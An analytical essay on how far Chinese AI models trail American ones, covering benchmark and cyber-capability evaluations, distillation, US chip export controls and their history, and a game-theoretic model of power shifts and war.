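On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, it had 2.8 trillion parameters and finished just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat both in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites that users see. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, noted that GPT-5.6 Sol was only seven days older than Kimi K3 and Fable 5 37 days older. Taken at face value, Moonshot's results meant that the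 gap had almost closed.

A joint British and American test a week later gave very different results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) asked each model to turn 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code he likes on the target. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the best American models managed it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary because they could run only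 a few tests.

A large difference in scores can reflect a short lag if the leader has just made a big jump. That April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had produced some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. Moonshot released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, a lag of about four months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

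Another result from the same autumn looks much worse for China. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its release on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). By early December it was twelfth, with 47 points to 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"; Qi, 2026) explains that Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October, adding harder reasoning, real software projects, scientific research and more questions that it keeps secret. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth under the old tests. Newer American models had also come out in the meantime, so the change of tests may not explain the whole fall.

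| Tester | Chinese model and tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, new simulated attacks | About 4 months |

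### Why the figures disagree

The measured lag can depend on the choice of tasks, even for a single model. CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. On one set of mathematics problems it beat GPT-5, which was three months old, so its lag there was under three months. On a software repair test it scored 56%, while Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May, scored 67%, so its lag there was more than five months.

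Chinese models also tend to look better on public benchmarks than on secret ones. In the spring tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a public mathematics benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a secret test in which models rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek's own results, on benchmarks it chose, put its model level with American ones about two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, so its figure of eight months deserves more weight.

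*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern in 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models trailed by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, or the test questions may end up in its training data. Copying another model may add to the difference if that model was good at familiar kinds of question. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* suggests that Chinese models may also do worse on tasks they have never seen. However, nearly all leading models now score above 90% on public mathematics tests, which would hide a difference between them even if no developer had tuned a model for the tests.

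Test conditions also affect the scores. The government testers switched off the outer safeguards on American models, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most those models could do, so the scores overstate how much help with hacking ordinary users get. But AISI made no special effort to get the open-weight models to perform at their best, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

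None of these methods covers models that companies haven't released. If an American company finishes a model in March and releases it in June, a Chinese model that matches it in October appears to be four months behind, when the real lag is seven. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but only unreleased American models make the gap look smaller than it is. AISI notes that the Anthropic model it used for comparison in December wasn't the company's most capable.

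Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different groups. AISI measures open-weight models against closed ones, while Epoch AI compares China with the United States. Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, but OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps the parameters of Qwen3-Max private. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the open-weight lag would grow without China falling any further behind.

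China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, measured the gap in performance rather than in months and put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. That could represent a few weeks' progress or a year's, depending on how hard the last few points are to gain. A gap in months is also hard to interpret when the leader speeds up. Qi cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, a rival seven months behind Anthropic lacks progress that would previously have taken about 13 months.

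### Why Chinese companies stay close

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as two leading Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. The essay considers three ways a company with a tenth of the computing power might avoid falling further behind every year: inventing better methods, copying other people's methods, and learning from rivals' models.

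Chinese researchers have invented better methods. DeepSeek found a way to compress the data a model stores about the text it has processed so far, so long texts take less memory. It also simplified the training of reasoning models by removing the second model that judged each answer. The model being trained generates several answers to the same question, and DeepSeek rewards those that beat the group's average. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about a tenth of the computation used for OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is largely guesswork. A company short of computing power has more reason to try a risky idea that might save a lot of it.

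But American companies have excellent researchers too, and more computing power for experiments. They can also read DeepSeek's papers, and an idea that both sides use doesn't close the gap between them. Qi thinks American companies have absorbed many Chinese ideas about efficiency, and that some American models now compete on cost as well as ability.

Copying from published work is quick. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months, some with much less computing power. As with the atomic bomb, it helped to know that it could be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a company that immediately understood a rival's new method would still have to train a new model, which might take three months. This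 probably helps to explain why careful measurements rarely show a lag much shorter than four months.

Chinese companies also learn from one another. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a wide range of Chinese developers working on efficient open-weight models. According to *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, DeepSeek releases a strong basic model and others improve on it. So a single company's computing budget understates the resources it can draw on.

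### What distillation can and cannot copy

The third method is distillation. A company sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, saves the responses, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need the stronger model's parameters. For a programming task, the finished code may be less valuable than the record of how the model read the existing program, found the fault, ran tests and corrected its mistakes.

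DeepSeek tested how much of R1's ability it could distill into smaller models by training them on R1's outputs. On competition mathematics, R1 scored 80%, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. The smallest model scored 34% on a difficult multiple-choice science test, where guessing would give 25%. Epoch AI concludes that distillation might reduce the computing power a company needs for a broad range of skills several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill, which is another reason why a distilled model may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

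Distillation needs little data. About four billion tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to copy much of R1's ability, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

That figure comes from Anthropic's accusation in February 2026 that groups linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September Anthropic reported a larger campaign and began to limit what outsiders could extract. The White House made a similar charge in April. In a memorandum quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), it said that copied models only appear to "perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost". China denies the accusations. Qi points out that the evidence comes from Anthropic's own investigation and that nobody can yet say how much distillation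 contributed to each Chinese model.

Kimi K3 seemed to fit the White House's description, since it was strong on ordinary benchmarks and weak at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* plausibly attributes the weakness to Anthropic's filters, which block advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. But three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the British institute's simulated attacks. Either Moonshot developed the skill largely by itself or the filters let through more than intended. Lebovic also disputes the White House's claim, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

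Some researchers think Americans exaggerate the effect of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that copied answers give a model a good start in reasoning but aren't the main source of Chinese progress. The larger gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. A company can't get those gains just by copying answers, because it has to build the practice tasks and pay for the computation. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) says distillation is a real problem and hard to stop, because large-scale copying can look like ordinary use, but that Chinese laboratories also have a fundamental ability of their own.

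### What would happen if the leader slowed down

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that for anyone who wants American companies to slow down, how the gap would change during the slowdown matters more than its present size. They divide Chinese capability into two parts. The home-grown part comes from China's own computing power, talent and data. The American-derived part comes from distillation, smuggled chips, practice tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers who return from the United States, and the use of American models to speed up research. If American progress slowed, the American-derived part would probably slow too.

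This changes the earlier calculation in which a leader working at a fraction *f* of its old speed uses up a lead of *L* months in *L* / (1 − *f*) months. That formula assumes that the follower keeps its pace. If only a share *h* of China's progress is home-grown and the rest slows as much as American progress does, China advances at *h* + (1 − *h*)*f*. It then gains only *h*(1 − *f*) months on the United States every month, and the lead lasts

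*L* / (*h*(1 − *f*)) months.

A seven-month American lead would last 14 months if American progress slowed to half speed and all of China's progress were home-grown. If 60% of China's progress were home-grown, the lead would last about 23 months. If American progress stopped completely, those figures would fall to seven months and nearly 12.

These figures are probably too optimistic. If the Americans slowed down, China could keep distilling the models they had already released until its own were about as good. Having no new American work to draw on would matter more when China tried to overtake. Epoch AI notes that of its three ways to save computing power, only faster invention gives a company a chance of passing the leader, because the other two mainly help it catch up.

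Nobody knows *h*, however. tilmanr and Schaeffer focus particularly on distillation because it may contribute a lot and American companies can do something about it. The companies' recent attempts to block it are a rough test, because Chinese models should start to fall behind if they depend heavily on copying. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. But Washington has also been tightening chip controls, so we couldn't tell which of the two had caused a wider gap.

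American companies' growing use of their own models for research further complicates the experiment. Like Amodei, Qi thinks this could entrench the American lead, though he sees too little evidence to say that it has done so yet. If it does, the gap might widen whether or not distillation had ever mattered much. A slowdown that restricted the use of AI in research, like the waiting periods Amodei proposes, would then give up one of the Americans' main advantages.

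## What export controls have changed

If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, American chip controls may be part of the reason. Governments have used export controls to hold rivals back before, and the longest attempt, against the Soviet bloc, lasted more than forty years.

### How a control works

An export control usually has four parts. The first is a list of items, defined by technical thresholds so that exporters and customs officers can tell what it covers. The second is a licence rule that sets out which buyers exporters need permission to supply and how officials will decide. Under a "presumption of denial", for example, officials refuse unless the exporter gives a very good reason. The third is cooperation from other countries that make the same items, which have to adopt similar rules. The fourth is enforcement, which involves inspecting shipments, checking on buyers and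 punishing violations.

Export controls hold back machines and parts better than ideas. People can share an idea with many others and still keep it, whereas a machine can be in only one factory at a time, and its owner may need the maker's spare parts and engineers for years. In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, advised the government to worry less about finished products and more about manufacturing know-how and the key equipment that goes with it. Know-how is the hardest thing to stop at a border, but it can also matter more than a finished product, because a computer factory can supply thousands of users while a single computer helps only one.

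A single supplier outside an export control can defeat it if that supplier can make enough to meet the buyer's needs. Suppose a buyer needs 100 machines a year, and four of the five countries that make them refuse to sell. If the fifth can make 100, the buyer can still get all of them, perhaps late and at a higher price, and the other four lose the business without reducing the buyer's supply. If the fifth can make only ten, the buyer falls 90 machines short each year.

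The United States also applies its export controls to some products made in other countries. Under its foreign direct product rule, a Taiwanese factory that uses American tools or software may need an American licence to sell its chips to China. The rule has wide reach because nearly all advanced chip factories use such tools.

### CoCom and its lists

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, started work in Paris in January 1950. It eventually had 17 members, consisting of Japan, Australia and most of NATO, but they never signed a treaty. CoCom kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear items and one for dual-use industrial goods, such as computers, machine tools and telecommunications equipment. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc generally had to ask for an exception, which any other member could veto. But each government enforced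 the rules at home, and CoCom couldn't punish violations.

The ban hurt Western Europe more than the United States because Western Europe had traded far more with the East. Congress passed a law in 1951 that threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Even so, the Europeans obtained large cuts to the lists of restricted goods in 1954, and in 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter rules that members had applied to China.

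The worst quarrel came in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with turbines that contained American technology, although CoCom did not restrict such equipment. Even Margaret Thatcher, his closest ally, objected, and he gave up within months. American companies also lost business. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1987 that export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985.

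### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet propellers

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four machines for milling ship propellers. The machines worked along nine axes. CoCom barred the sale of machine tools that could coordinate more than two at once, so Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials it was exporting a simpler model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad for about $17 million.

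A smoothly milled propeller makes less noise, and Western navies tracked Soviet submarines by listening for them. In 1985, an employee of the Japanese trading company that handled Toshiba Machine's sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union reported the deal to CoCom, but Toshiba Machine denied the charge and Japanese officials believed the company. Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives only in 1987, after heavy American pressure. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Congress later banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years.

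It's doubtful how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. Its submarines had begun to get quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, and the American spy John Walker had let Moscow know how easily the US Navy could track them. Norwegian police also found that companies in several other CoCom countries had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines during the 1970s, so the control seems to have been failing for years before the scandal.

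### Did CoCom slow Soviet computing?

IBM began delivering its System/360 computers in 1965, and factories in the Soviet bloc began delivering copies, the Ryad series, about seven years later. The American company DEC launched its VAX-11/780 in 1977, and the Soviet copy went into production about ten years later. Western estimates from the 1980s generally put Soviet computing five to ten years behind, depending on the type of machine.

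CoCom's controls don't account for all of that lag. Soviet planners rewarded factories for quantity, so quality was poor and few people wrote good software. In the late 1960s the government chose to copy IBM rather than develop its own designs, which more or less guaranteed that it would stay behind. Before that, Soviet engineers working under CoCom's controls had built the BESM-6, which trailed the fastest American computers by only a few years. The delay that CoCom caused is the actual lag minus the lag the Soviet Union would have had without the controls, and nobody has a convincing estimate of the latter.

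There is better evidence that going without Western suppliers was expensive. East Germany spent billions of marks on making its own chips. In October 1989 its chief planner reported that a 256-kilobit memory chip cost 534 marks to make, while the world price was four or five Western marks. After adjusting for the weak East German currency, that was more than twenty times the world price.

Smuggling helped the Soviet bloc too. In 1983 West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of an advanced VAX computer on its way to the Soviet Union. Sweden was neutral and had never joined CoCom, which made it a convenient route.

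CoCom closed in March 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Russia belongs to the new body, and members decide for themselves what to export. The United States therefore has no equivalent of CoCom to use against China and has to persuade the other suppliers one at a time.

### Controls aimed at weaker states

Seven Western powers announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to stop countries with little rocket industry from developing one, rather than to slow an equally advanced rival. They agreed to refuse nearly all exports of rockets that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, roughly what an early nuclear warhead would need.

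Export controls have had some success at the easier task of keeping missiles from less industrialized states. Argentina, for example, gave up its Condor II missile under pressure from the United States and others. But North Korea stayed outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, learned to copy Soviet Scud missiles, and sold missiles to Iran and others. If one poor country could undermine the regime this much, a similar agreement would have little hope of keeping missiles from a state with China's industry.

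### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American chip rules. It scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992.

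In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 on its measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same score as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later slowed the H100's data links in the same way to make the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote software to compensate for the slower links.

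BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. It also began counting performance per square millimetre, so that companies couldn't split one powerful chip into several weaker ones. The new rules covered subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world. They also covered exports to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below a new threshold of 2,400, but had faster memory than the H100. Fast memory matters a great deal when a model answers questions, so the H20 was much more useful than its score suggested.

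| Chip | TPP | What the rules did |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | Restricted in 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | Allowed in 2022 because of slower links, restricted in 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Allowed in 2023, restricted in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Restricted until BIS offered case-by-case licences in January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | Same as the H200 |
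| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Restricted |

The 2022 rules also covered equipment for making advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of it, didn't adopt matching rules until 2023, and Chinese factories used the time to stock up. In early 2024, about half of ASML's machine sales still went to China, and many were for older models that the Dutch rules allowed.

In December 2024, two years after the first rules, BIS restricted more chipmaking tools and the fast memory that AI chips need. By then Chinese companies had stockpiled memory as well. Huawei's AI chips had also used large numbers of processors that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made for another Chinese company. In January 2025 BIS told chip factories to assume that an advanced chip was for a restricted data centre unless the customer could show otherwise.

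### The diffusion rule and the reversals

By 2025 the biggest gap in the controls was resale through other countries. A smuggler could buy chips legally in Malaysia or Singapore and send them on to China. Estimates of this trade are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between ten thousand and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

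In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. It exempted 18 close allies and capped how much computing power most other countries could buy. A small buyer could still get chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The rule also covered the parameters of the most powerful private models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

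Chip companies opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, as did many of the countries whose chip imports it capped. In May 2025, two days before most of it was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy on China itself also changed direction repeatedly. In April 2025 Washington required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, citing security risks. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, in return for 25% of the revenue.

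BIS (2026) put this into a rule in January, with case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits are just above AMD's MI325X. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions. Sellers had to show, for instance, that they would export no more than half as much processing power as they shipped to American customers, which is a generous limit for a policy meant to keep China far behind.

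### Renting what you can't buy

A Chinese company can rent thousands of chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet without bringing them into China. For years this was largely legal, because BIS controlled where the chips went and paid much less attention to who used them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to this gap, and that by August an American agency was investigating how Chinese companies rented chips abroad.

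The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close the remote-access gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or owned by Chinese parents. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had about 32 million TPP, so a data centre that rented it out to such a company today would be well over the limit.

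Operators can't easily avoid the rule by spreading chips across several sites, because BIS counts data centres that share work as a single system. But a Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips at each of many separate sites, which would work well for running a large model for customers, though poorly for training one.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of smuggling. It formally repeals most of the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster call some of the new rule's claims about earlier rentals "contestable", so companies may dispute whether those rentals broke the law.

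The market reacted quickly. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, chip sellers had told cloud companies they would get no chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese customers. That condition is stricter than the rule itself. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told its partners to keep at least 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

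Congress may tighten the controls further through the annual defence bill. The text, which a senior House Republican released on 8 December, includes three chip measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The Chip Security Act would make companies keep track of their chips. The MATCH Act would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, though in a former official's view its sponsors had softened it (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, so no administration could drop that policy as easily as the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule.

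The House could vote on the bill within days. A year earlier Nvidia, with the White House's support, had persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure. The company's position was weaker this time because American prosecutors were investigating whether one of its customers, Megaspeed of Singapore, had helped smuggle Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### How much computing power China has

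In 2025 Epoch AI surveyed large AI computing clusters and found about 75% of their capacity in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, and it classified clusters by location, so it didn't count chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia as Chinese. If the five-to-one ratio is right and better methods make chips four times as productive each year, the earlier formula gives China a lag of about 14 months. Testers have mostly found a lag of four to eight months. Either Chinese companies had more computing power than Epoch AI counted, or they made up for the shortage in other ways, such as distillation.

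Smuggling may explain some of the difference. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. A data centre uses roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts for each advanced chip, including cooling, so this is about 750,000 to a million chips. At $25,000 each, they would cost about $19 billion to $25 billion. In January 2025 Amodei argued that traders could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide ten billion dollars' worth. If the true amount is even half this estimate, he was too optimistic about enforcement.

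Chinese chipmakers haven't filled the gap. Huawei is forecast to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and its chips are of lower quality. To compete with Nvidia's best systems, Huawei wires together 384 of its own chips, which provides plenty of computing power but uses about four times as much electricity as the competing Nvidia system. China can supply the electricity, but it has more trouble making enough chips without ASML's most advanced machines, which the Dutch government has never let it buy.

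Prices are also useful evidence, because smugglers' customers pay extra only for something they can't easily get elsewhere. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million by early November. The cost of renting a B300 on the open market fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. An effective control should produce this combination of scarcity in China and falling prices elsewhere, but two prices over a few weeks are limited evidence.

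### What Moonshot expects

The most direct evidence about the new rule comes from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and it expects that to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its competitor Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. Better safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and the computing restrictions could push it into 2027.

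Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year could add three months to its average lag behind American models. Suppose each new Moonshot model matches American models that are four months old. With releases every six months, the lag grows from four months on release day to ten just before the next release, and averages seven. With yearly releases, it grows from four months to 16 and averages ten. Other Chinese companies would also release models in between.

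But if a year's work now produces only as much progress as six months' work did before, Moonshot will fall another six months behind every year, or a year and a half over three years. It is unclear from the sources which of these Moonshot expects. The forecast is also the company's own, and Moonshot has some reason to sound desperate if it wants help from Beijing, or calm if it wants investors.

Chinese companies are also adapting. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

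### China's own controls

China can also use export controls. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, missiles and wind turbines. In April 2025, during a tariff war, China began requiring licences to export seven of them and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for lack of magnets. When the United States let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again that July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on magnets.

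In October 2025 Beijing went further and claimed authority over foreign products containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths by value, a rule much like the American foreign direct product rule. Three weeks later the two governments agreed to a truce, and China suspended the October measures for a year. China objected again in July 2026, when members of Congress moved to add the three chip measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

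CoCom never faced a threat like China's controls on rare earths, because the Soviet Union supplied little that Western factories couldn't get elsewhere. But China's controls share a weakness with other export controls, because they raise prices and so encourage other countries with rare earth deposits to build their own refineries. Building refineries takes years, as does building a chip industry.

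### Delay or self-reliance?

Defenders of the controls can make a good case. China has excellent engineers, cheap electricity and a government willing to spend, yet its companies still smuggle Nvidia's chips and pay heavily for them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. Most of the evasion went through gaps that Washington left open for years, and strict controls have barely started, so the lag of four to eight months shows what loose controls achieved.

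Critics also have a good case that the controls have helped China's own chip industry. Before the controls, Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips, and Huawei struggled to find customers for its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The money that Chinese companies used to spend on those chips can now pay for Chinese research. Chinese chip factories also have a strong reason to try the local tools they used to avoid, and this use helps toolmakers improve their products. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen, with the help of former ASML engineers, had built a prototype of the type of machine that only ASML sells. It hadn't yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

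The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and published ambitious targets the following year. The controls probably changed private companies' behaviour more than the government's, because companies had previously been free to ignore the targets and buy the better product.

Both sides of the argument over chip controls may be right, because controls could set China back at first but help it later. Much of the disagreement is about when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose that without controls China would have made first-rate AI chips by 2040, and that with them it will do so by 2034 but be a year further behind until then. Someone who expects AI to transform the balance of power before 2030 should welcome that trade-off, while someone who expects a long rivalry should regret it.

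Better data would still narrow the disagreement, especially figures on how many advanced chips Chinese factories make each month and what share of them work. Researchers could also compare chipmaking tools that America restricted with similar ones that it didn't. If the controls sped up self-reliance, Chinese toolmakers should have progressed faster on the restricted tools, even where Beijing's subsidies were about the same.

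The November rule offers another way to test the effect of export controls, because some Chinese companies rented most of their computing power abroad while others relied on chips at home. If the renters fall behind the others during 2027, the likely cause is the loss of computing power, since the crackdown on distillation affects both groups. If both groups slow down equally, the rule may have contributed little to the slowdown.

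## Whether near-equal arrival makes war more or less likely

The United States uses export controls to lengthen its lead over China. But the further ahead a state is, the more power it stands to lose if its rival catches up. Large, sudden losses of power can give states a reason to fight. A longer lead could therefore make war more or less likely, depending on whether it lasts.

### The promise a rising state can't make

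War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some deal that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become stronger can offer generous terms now, but it can't credibly promise to keep them, because no court can stop it from demanding more once it is stronger. Its rival may prefer to fight while the odds are still good.

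Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army. Even if Russia never attacked, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. A Russian promise of restraint would have been worthless once the army had grown. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders at first hoped Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

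A small model shows when the problem leads to war. Two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and the winner of a war this year takes both. The rising state would win a war with probability *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ next year. Fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by *a* and the rising state's by *b*.

- If the declining state attacks now, it expects 2(1 − *p*₁) − *a*.
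- If it waits, it can get at most all of this year's prize, worth 1. Next year the rising state won't accept less than it could win by fighting, *p*₂ − *b*, which leaves at most 1 − *p*₂ + *b*.

Attacking is better when 2(1 − *p*₁) − *a* is greater than 2 − *p*₂ + *b*, which simplifies to

*p*₂ − 2*p*₁ > *a* + *b*.

The table shows how this applies to a weak state about to get a powerful weapon and to a rival that is already nearly equal. In both cases, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.2.

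| | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₂ − 2*p*₁ | *a* + *b* | Value of attacking | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rival, large shift | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Attack |
| Near-equal rival, small shift | 0.45 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | No attack |

In the first row, the state with a reason to attack is the one that has been far ahead. If two rivals get a weapon at nearly the same time, neither has a large advantage to lose, so in the model war is less likely than when a long lead ends suddenly. This argument does not apply to a long lead that never ends.

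### Equal today, unequal tomorrow

This model overstates how safe equality is. If *p*₁ is 0.5, then *p*₂ − 2*p*₁ can't be above zero, so equal states never fight in the model, however large the coming shift. That is only because the model stops after two years. With just two years to divide, the rising state can hand over half of the total by giving up this year's whole prize.

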